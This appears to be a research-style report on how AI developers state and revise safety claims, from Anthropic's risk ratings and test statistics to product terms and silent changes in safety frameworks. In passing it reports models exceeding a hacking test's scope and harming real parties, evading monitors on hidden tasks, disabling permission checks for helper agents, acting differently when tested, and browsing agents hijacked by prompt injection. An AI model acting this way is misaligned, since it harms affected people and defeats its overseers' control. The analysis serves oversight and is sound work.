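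In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4, after reviewing the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. In February 2026, it called the risk "very low but not negligible" for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed with the overall rating, but found several of the supporting claims weaker than Anthropic had presented them. METR also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that the assessment had missed more.

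In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had by then identified alignment failures in the model. On 30 June, in the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The comparisons are more informative than the words "very low", because they show that the risk had risen twice while the rating stayed the same. Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 "very low", based largely on the model's similarity to earlier ones.

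In August, Anthropic raised the risk rating to "low". It said that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in hacking tests had made it more uncertain, though it believed its arguments "likely still supported" a lower rating. The disclosures included Anthropic's own three incidents and a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

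A developer can reasonably raise a risk rating because of doubt alone. Suppose its safety argument implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but the developer is only 80 per cent sure that the argument holds. If the chance is 1 in 100 when the argument fails, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 1 in 480. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

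Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also grades the parts of its argument. It says a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and is still unknown to Anthropic. Two of the four supporting claims use "unlikely" and the other two use "somewhat unlikely". A conclusion can be more certain than any of the claims supporting it if those claims are independent. For example, if the odds start even and four independent pieces of evidence each cut them to a third of their previous value, the final odds are 1 to 81, or about 1 per cent. If all four share a blind spot, they may count as only one piece of evidence, which leaves odds of 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. Models that hide their aims from testers could create such a blind spot, since the hiding might distort both the latest assessment and Anthropic's experience with earlier models.

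In September, Anthropic kept its risk rating for Mythos 5.1 at "low", based on a comparison with earlier models. In one test of completing hidden tasks without detection, the new model did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it had strengthened its monitor since Mythos Preview. That model had evaded the older monitor in 15 per cent of attempts, while Mythos 5.1 evaded the newer one in 13.9 per cent when it reasoned before acting and 22 per cent when it did not. Anthropic judged that the argument for low risk was not significantly weaker. That is plausible for a single step, but a series of small increases can add up to a large one. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk was still low for the next model.

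Reporters can leave out these distinctions. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the sabotage risk "low, but not negligible", omitting the word "very" before "low". Six months later, Anthropic itself dropped "very" and described the change as an increase in risk.

### How readers interpret "unlikely"

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, described an early example of people taking the same phrase to mean different odds in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, and was surprised to learn that an official had understood it to be much lower. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what they had meant, their answers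 ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines its terms in advance:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers understand the terms as intended. In experiments with sentences from the panel's reports, David Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that readers interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the probability range than the panel intended. They took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the panel meant, even when they had the scale to hand. A later study by Budescu's group in 24 countries found that readers came closer to the intended meaning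 when the numbers appeared next to the words.

AI developers could not simply borrow the scale. It would allow a catastrophe with a 10 per cent chance to be called "very unlikely", and "low" and "very low" might both fall in its bottom band. A useful scale for catastrophic risk would need to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. Developers can fairly object that nobody can estimate such risks that precisely, but even a wide range would be more informative than an adjective. The summary of Anthropic's September card gives no figure for either "low" or "very low".

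The panel rates its confidence separately from likelihood, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Under that system, Anthropic could have explained its August change more clearly by keeping the likelihood at "very low" and reducing its confidence.

### What a clean test record can show

If a developer attacks a safeguard 300 times and it never fails, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attacks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

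Statisticians use that 5 per cent to set an upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. If n independent trials produce no failures, the limit is the rate p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. It is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
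|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column matters because popular models answer very many requests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. At a rate just under that limit, a million completions would include nearly 100 cases.

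The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the safeguard will face in use. Skilled attackers break this assumption because they look for the weakest point. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the method. Blocking every known jailbreak also puts no upper limit on how well a new one will work. When Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, the skill of the people who looked and the time they spent matter more than the number of attempts.

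The assumption also fails if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Three million clean trials would then show only how it behaves in tests it can recognise. This was METR's main disagreement with the February 2026 sabotage report. In August, Anthropic listed as one of the report's limitations that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic's four hacking incidents involved the opposite mistake. According to Anthropic, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. If Claude is more careful when it believes the consequences are real, it may have behaved worse in those tests than it would in ordinary use. Running more trials doesn't remove either kind of confusion, so developers also need more realistic tests and evidence from inside the model.

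### Do the published results support the conclusions?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that the companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, especially for biological and cyber risks, where models often scored well. He also thought the companies did not draw out their models' full abilities and shared too little for outsiders to judge how large the shortfall was.

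OpenAI's April 2025 card for its o3 model illustrates the complaint. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one that was becoming too easy, and matched or beat the human expert baseline on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which put o3 just below the High threshold. It did not say what score would have put the model above the threshold, so a reader could not get from the scores to the conclusion. The conclusion may still have been right, since a model can answer expert questions without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work.

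A developer can reply that it bases such decisions on more than it publishes, and that some details would help attackers or competitors. METR's reviews give this defence mixed support. METR agreed with the overall rating for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it doubted the supporting claims. But after seeing non-public material on automated research, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the "very low" rating it gave, which was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

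Anthropic has since made some of its reasoning easier to check. Its September card says that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85 per cent on CoBench, a test of diagnosing real problems from the company's own engineering work. Anthropic has thus said in advance that a lower score would be evidence against a model having reached the threshold, though a score of 85 would not prove that it had. The summary also describes METR's findings as "consistent with" Anthropic's assessment of automated research. METR thought Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to automate large research projects fully and reliably, but added in a footnote that its work "was not meant to verify" compliance with any threshold.

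In November 2026, Mowshowitz was still asking what higher biology score would have triggered the next threshold. He called such decisions "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them were good. He objected most strongly to Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic published that finding days after METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times.

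Mowshowitz had been kinder about the 186-page August risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he admits he was wrong to doubt that such reports would be useful, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. A developer can be frank about its evidence and still draw a conclusion that the evidence doesn't fully support.

Reporting standards are meant to make gaps in developers' reports easier to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets 28 criteria in six categories for reports of chemical and biological tests, and gives examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade finished reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others left out, but all three were weak on sample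 test questions and on how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities. A model could still be dangerous if its report met every criterion, but outsiders would be better able to tell.

Outside reviews need the same kind of detail. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Two of METR's reviews of the August 2026 report differed in their access and publication terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For its November review of the section on automated research, METR had extensive non-public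 data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had.

### Edits after publication

Developers sometimes change these documents after publishing them. The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June 2026 and recorded the change in the card's changelog. Anyone who read only the original summary saw a higher risk than Anthropic meant to report, although the company adopted "low" two months later. In the same changelog, Anthropic also admitted that it had described a grading improvement it had not yet used for the published scores.

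In April, three days after publishing its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic made more substantive edits to it. The original gave the impression that attackers had tested the company's whole system for monitoring training. Anthropic clarified that they had tested only "one key component". It also narrowed some statements about future risk to failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview. It did not change the risk rating of "very low".

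Outside review can lead to changes too. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published both its original and updated reviews of the February section on automated research, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. A citation of a system card or risk report therefore needs the version's date as well as the title.

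## How do product pages and terms of use describe safety to customers?

A developer writes its product pages to sell an AI system and its terms of use to limit its liability if the system fails. It can honestly recommend a product for serious work in the first and refuse responsibility for the results in the second. The two statements become hard to reconcile when a customer who believed one would have no reason to believe the other.

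### Copilot and "entertainment purposes only"

In November 2026, Microsoft's sign-in page for its Copilot assistant described it as "AI built to help you get things done". In the consumer terms that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that Copilot "is for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it "for important advice". Microsoft also gives no warranty in those terms and holds users "solely responsible" for anything Copilot does at their request. Users agree to cover Microsoft's losses and legal fees from claims arising from their use of Copilot. The terms generally don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version sold for work.

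People noticed the line in spring 2026 and mocked it on social media. According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing and said the company would change it in the next update. The statement did not include the new wording. Microsoft also told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was meant for all use cases.

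"Legacy language" only partly explains the wording. Microsoft had described the services as being "for entertainment purposes" since 2023, but it added the word "only" when it rewrote the terms in October 2025, long after the Bing launch. The new terms also added rules for shopping through Copilot and for Copilot Actions, which carry out tasks for the user. Microsoft thus narrowed the product's stated purpose while extending the terms to uses that few people would call entertainment. Its summary of changes mentions the new features and a "clearer and simpler" text, but not the added word.

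Other developers also disclaim accuracy, but their wording conflicts less with their marketing. ITPro found that OpenAI and xAI ask users not to treat output as the "sole source of truth or factual information, or as professional advice", while Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate". Users can follow that advice by checking important answers elsewhere. Microsoft gives similar advice earlier in its terms, telling users to check information before they make decisions. But the entertainment line, taken literally, would rule out most of the uses Microsoft promotes for Copilot.

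### Recall and "privacy you can trust"

Recall takes regular snapshots of what is on a computer's screen so the user can search for it later. On 20 May 2024, Microsoft promised in *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* that snapshots would stay on the user's machine and that users were "always in control with privacy you can trust".

Fortune (2024) pointed out two days later that anyone who clicked past the Recall settings would have snapshots saved by default. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in the blog post *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall*, raised a more serious objection. He reported that Recall stored the text of everything the user had viewed in a plain-text database, and he disputed Microsoft's statement to journalists that a hacker could not take this data remotely. The promise of local storage could be entirely true and still offer little reassurance, because it keeps the snapshots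 off Microsoft's servers but doesn't stop a criminal who gets into the computer from reaching whatever is stored there unprotected.

Microsoft responded by changing the product. On 7 June, it announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, the company's sign-in system, and prove they were present before searching their history. Microsoft also encrypted the search database and set snapshots to be decrypted only after the user signed in. On 13 June, it postponed the broad release planned for 18 June and said that volunteer testers would get Recall first.

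Microsoft edited the launch post on 17 June, with a note that information about Recall "was updated", and the edited post still contains the slogan "privacy you can trust". Recall's safeguards had become much stronger in under a month, so a reader who compared only the wording would miss the improvement.

### The warning about Windows agents

Microsoft was more cautious when it began adding AI agents to Windows in late 2025. These agents can click, type and open files on a user's behalf. Microsoft left the feature off by default. Its support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), warns that AI models "occasionally may hallucinate" and that malicious content in a document or on screen can override an agent's instructions, which could lead to data theft or malware. The same page tells users they can delegate tasks "while retaining full control", which is hard to reconcile with the warning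 about overridden instructions.

Microsoft later changed the advice. In November, Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quoted the recommendation to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". Brink's copy in *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* includes the full sentence. That sentence was gone by the 5 December update. Microsoft now recommends that users read the page and "understand the security implications of enabling an agent", but no longer makes that understanding a condition for turning the feature on. The editor's note attributes the December update to support for agent connectors, which link agents to apps and system tools, and does not mention the warning.

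The controls became stricter over the same period. In November, turning on the setting let agents read and change files in six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. In newer test builds, Windows asks users for consent by default and lets them set each agent's access separately. This added control arguably made a softer warning reasonable, though Microsoft did not give that reason.

### ChatGPT in long conversations

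Companies also describe their safeguards in general statements that are of little use to customers. OpenAI's public safety page describes teaching AI right from wrong, filtering harmful content and testing with experts. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded that OpenAI removed three sentences about testing and real-world feedback from the page on 24 May 2026. Its automated analysis found that the practices described were substantially the same.

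OpenAI had been far more specific in August 2025, when the family of a teenager who had died by suicide was suing it. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a model that correctly points a user to a crisis line at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

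OpenAI hedged this admission with "can sometimes" and "may". The news story *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* made the stronger claim that the safeguards "may completely break down" in extended conversations. OpenAI gave no failure rate that would show which description was more accurate. Still, its statement told parents something they could act on, that the product can become less safe in long conversations. They would not have learned this from a general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

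OpenAI later reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that its work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. A relative figure helps readers judge progress but does not show how many failures remain. If 10 in every 1,000 responses had fallen short before, 2 to 3.5 still would.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported a further gain from giving the model short summaries of earlier safety-relevant context. Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The company had moved from a general admission to reporting measured improvements, but it still called recognising risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". In another update, OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations about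 mental health, and said that a court had combined several related lawsuits into one California proceeding.

### Web pages that hijack browsing agents

An agent that browses the web reads pages written by strangers and may mistake text on a page for an instruction from its user. Developers call this prompt injection. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge the danger, but they have differed in how readily they quantify it.

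| Date | Developer and product | Published failure rate | Description of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI, Operator | 23% across 31 test scenarios, before a separate monitor | A risk that its safeguards reduce |
| August 2025 | Anthropic, Claude for Chrome | 11.2% with safeguards, 23.6% without | A reason to limit the first release |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 as a browsing agent | About 1% | "No browser agent is immune" |
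| December 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Atlas | None in the announcement | "Unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" |

Anthropic published its August figures in the product announcement, where prospective users would see them. It reported that 11.2 per cent of attacks still worked after it had added safeguards, which is an unusual thing to tell customers at a launch. The November figure of 1 per cent came from a different test with a more adaptive attacker, so the drop does not measure improvement exactly. Anthropic wrote that even 1 per cent was a meaningful risk.

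OpenAI had published a rate for Operator, its first browsing agent, but in a system card that few customers would read. In a December post about its Atlas browser, it compared prompt injection to scams, which people can reduce but never eliminate. Customers would benefit from having both this comparison and figures like Anthropic's. The comparison is probably the more honest description of the long-term problem, but Anthropic's figures are more useful for deciding whether to let an agent into an email account today, provided that real attackers resemble the ones in the test.

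### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to draft clinical notes and summaries for hospitals. In September 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general over how it had advertised the software's accuracy. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

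Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The two limits are the same number. Neither means much until the company explains what counts as severe or critical, and whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or individual facts. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, the advertised limit would have allowed severe errors in up to 54 of them.

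By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding a severe error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such errors was below 1 in 100,000. Texas alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have broken its consumer-protection law.

Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that Pieces agreed in the settlement to define its accuracy metrics clearly and conspicuously in its advertising. It could instead have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces also had to tell customers about known uses of its products that could cause harm. The settlement did not establish the true error rate or require Pieces to pay a penalty.

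Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. It told HIPAA Journal that it had signed the five-year agreement to show leadership and transparency, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Hospitals could now ask what the rate measured.

### Tesla's product names

California's case against Tesla was about product names, which contain no figures to check. Tesla sold driver-assistance systems as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although a human driver had to supervise both. On 16 December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla had used these terms misleadingly (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

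Tesla had the common defence that it also told drivers to stay attentive. When the department brought the case in 2022, the department argued that a disclaimer contradicting the product's name did not remedy the violation. The judge did not accept Tesla's defence either. Electrek (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

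The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot". Tesla stopped using the term to market its cars in California and added a clarification to "Full Self-Driving" that the driver must supervise. In January, it had also ended the Autopilot product itself in the United States. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* reports that in February 2026 the department said Tesla had taken "corrective action" and would avoid the suspension.

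The remedy added a note about supervision to the name "Full Self-Driving", where a buyer cannot miss it, though the name is still an odd description of a car that needs a driver. Microsoft, by contrast, put its promise on the product page and the correction, its line about entertainment, in a list of disclosures deep in the terms.

### Do users read the warnings?

Very few people open the terms of use. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked the browsing of about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), asked 543 students to join an invented social network and found that 98 per cent missed a clause in its terms requiring them to hand over their first-born child.

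People pay more attention to a warning that interrupts them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing, but about 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which were more often false alarms. This study and both studies of terms predate today's AI products, but they suggest that companies should show a warning rarely and at the moment of decision if they want users to heed it.

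By that standard, Microsoft's entertainment line mainly protected Microsoft. It appeared in a document that customers seldom read, and it treated a recipe and a medical question alike. Microsoft can answer that a contract is the proper place to allocate legal risk, and that it gave practical advice in the same document. OpenAI's statement about long conversations was more informative, although people suing the company could cite it as an admission. But OpenAI published it in a blog post, which someone in the middle of a long conversation is unlikely to be reading. ChatGPT's reminders to take a break are better timed because they appear during long sessions.

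The warning about Windows agents falls between these. Microsoft linked it to a setting that users had to turn on deliberately, so anyone deciding whether to do so had a reason to read it. But only an administrator can turn the setting on, and that enables it for everyone who uses the computer, including people who have never seen the warning. The warning was also not easy to understand. One reader commenting below Brink's instructions wondered what "agent" and "agentic" meant.

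In November 2025, even an administrator who understood the whole warning could do little to reduce the risk except leave the feature off. Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks* quotes an Ars Technica reporter who asked Microsoft how people should keep their devices from being compromised, but the company declined to provide details.

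## How much of the change do developers disclose?

When Microsoft rewrote its Copilot terms in October 2025, it added the word "only" but did not mention this in its summary of changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework narrowed the promise to test fine-tuned models, and its change log likewise left this out. Zhu measured how often developers make such "silent revisions" to safety frameworks, defined as material changes that the developer's own account of the new version does not identify.

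### How Zhu counted

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve published frameworks. Nine of these are files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions, which made 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full, matching each commitment in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one and then looking for new ones. This produced a list of 710 commitments.

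For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account could be a changelog, a redline or an announcement, but not press coverage or an employee's personal remarks. The table shows the three possible answers for Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0, which made 86 material changes.

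| Code | What a reader of the account learns | Example | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Anthropic dropped its promise to delete model weights as a last resort. It had announced a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments" | 28 |
| Partly announced | That something changed in this area | Anthropic gave the new schedule for risk reports but did not say it had dropped the old trigger for a full assessment | 31 |
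| Silent | Nothing | Anthropic stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards | 27 |

Zhu then calculates two rates:

> Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
>
> Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

For version 3.0, the strict rate is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 0.67, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 0.31. The strict rate suits readers who want to know from the account alone what the developer still promises. Readers willing to compare the two texts can use the lenient rate, since they only need to know where to look.

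Eight of the traced revisions came with an account of the changes. Together they contained 392 material changes, of which 64 per cent were silent on the strict reading and 30 per cent on the lenient one. Only the strict reading counts as silent the 34 per cent of changes that developers partly announced, naming the subject but not saying how it had changed.

These figures leave out xAI, which made 88 material changes in four revisions and explained none of them. Counting those changes as silent would raise the rates to 71 and 43 per cent. The figures also leave out the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, and including them would lower the rates.

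### Redlines, lists, narratives and nothing

| Form of account | What the developer publishes | Revisions | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | A marked-up copy showing every edit | Anthropic 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 | 0%, by definition |
| Itemised list | Separate entries for individual changes | Anthropic 2.0 and 2.1, OpenAI 2, Google DeepMind 3.1, Meta 2, Microsoft 2026 | 61% |
| Narrative | Prose, usually an announcement | Anthropic 3.0, Google DeepMind 2.0 and 3.0, Naver 2.0 | 70% |
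| None | Nothing | All four xAI revisions | Not calculated |

The rates for lists and narratives each leave out one revision that Zhu did not trace, Anthropic's 2.1 and Google DeepMind's 2.0.

Lists did a little better than narratives, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions as narratives, about one in eight produces a gap at least as large as the observed one.

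| Revision | Words in the account | Items listed | Material changes | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
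| Naver 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Longer accounts did not necessarily disclose a larger share of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, yet on the strict reading it left out two-thirds of the changes. Google's account of version 3.1 left out the smallest share and was a fortieth as long.

Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more. The rank correlation between the number of items and the strict rate is −0.58, where −1 would mean that more items always went with less silence. This is weak evidence because it comes from only eight revisions, and the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. OpenAI and Microsoft both listed one item for every three and a half material changes, yet OpenAI's strict rate was 57 per cent and Microsoft's was 86 per cent. The content of the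 items probably matters more than their number. In one of its six items, for example, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting" its review schedule without disclosing that the interval had doubled.

### What a redline adds

Zhu sets the rate of undisclosed changes at zero for redlines because a redline shows every edit. To check this, Zhu traced the redline for Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all five marked in the redline.

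On its policy page, Anthropic also described the revision as "two minor updates" that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Someone who relied on that entry and the changelog would have missed two of the five changes on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading. The change that neither text mentioned affects which internal models a risk report has to cover.

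A weakness of redlines is that they give a corrected date the same prominence as a dropped promise. In the redline Zhu traced, six of the 15 marked passages were editorial. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic published no statement of whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

Anthropic has published redlines for five of the eight revisions to its policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest. A list of changes would have been most useful for that version, although a redline of a complete rewrite would have marked almost every line. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to record "the differences from the prior draft" in the changelog whenever it updates the text. The entry for 3.4 lists five changes and gives reasons for most of them. In the entry for 3.0, Anthropic calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to its announcement, which discusses "some of the thinking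 behind the changes".

Anthropic discloses changes to its safety roadmap more fully. It moves each goal it has completed or "meaningfully modified" to a public archive, with the original wording, the date it set the goal and the outcome. Readers can therefore check the original wording without having saved a copy.

### Do developers hide the weakenings?

Across all twelve traced pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among recommendations that do not bind the developer. The share stays between 67 and 78 per cent if any one developer is left out.

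The 75 per cent figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would fall to 48 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is better for judging how durable a promise is, because it covers only promises developers had already made. It is a poor measure of whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker, because a company can drop one strict promise and add several useful ones.

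Developers were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings and 62 per cent of additions. On the lenient reading the difference nearly disappears, with 33 per cent of weakenings silent and 30 per cent of strengthenings. So developers pointed readers to the right subject about equally often in both cases, but they were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than to say that one had become stronger. They only partly announced 37 per cent of weakenings and 22 per cent of strengthenings.

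It is plausible, but not firmly established, that developers disclose weakenings less often than strengthenings. Zhu calculates that a gap as large as the strict one would arise only about 2 per cent of the time if direction made no difference. But the test treats each change as independent, although a single changelog may account for dozens of them. Zhu warns that this kind of test overstates precision when comparing lists with narratives, and the same problem applies here. Weakenings were also the more silent group in seven of the eight revisions, which gives some separate support. In one of those seven, Anthropic's version 3.0, the gap was only 77 per cent against 75, and the second figure is based on just four changes.

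Even a firm pattern would not show that anyone meant to hide a change. Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. In Diane Vaughan's account of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, specialists each saw their own part of the problem and nobody saw the whole. A changelog written under those conditions would have gaps, but would not be especially likely to omit weakenings. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described organisations that display one set of rules to outsiders and work by another, which would make unfavourable changes harder to see. Zhu thinks the second explanation better fits the difference in disclosure between weakenings and strengthenings, but does not infer a motive. Changelog writers may simply be keener to describe the new measures they worked on.

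### How reliable are the numbers?

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, helped with the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. Zhu then had the model repeat the coding three times and re-examined all 249 commitments on which any run disagreed with the existing codes.

That re-examination barely changed the strict rate, from 67 to 64 per cent, but cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent. Most of the corrections concerned whether a vague changelog line was specific enough to count as a partial announcement. The strict rate is therefore much more dependable than the lenient one, though weakenings look more likely to go unannounced only under the strict reading.

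Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed almost completely with Zhu on which changes were material. Agreement on whether the developer had announced those changes was lower, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The two models' strict rates for the sample were still close to Zhu's 58 per cent, at 52 and 55 per cent.

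Zhu, who also wrote the codebook, was the only human to code any of the changes. Every model involved came from Anthropic, and Anthropic's two traced revisions that came with an account of the changes supply 42 per cent of the changes behind the headline rates. The results show no sign of favouritism, but a second human coder or another company's model would be a better check. Zhu has published the documents, codes and reasons so that others can carry out such a check.

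Some of Zhu's codes are debatable. Zhu classifies Anthropic's 2024 decision to allow interim measures where it had promised to pause as a silent change. Anthropic did describe the new version as "more flexible" in the changelog, and a generous reader might count that as a partial announcement. Zhu's rules exclude such general statements, which is reasonable here because Anthropic said in the same sentence that the central commitment was unchanged.

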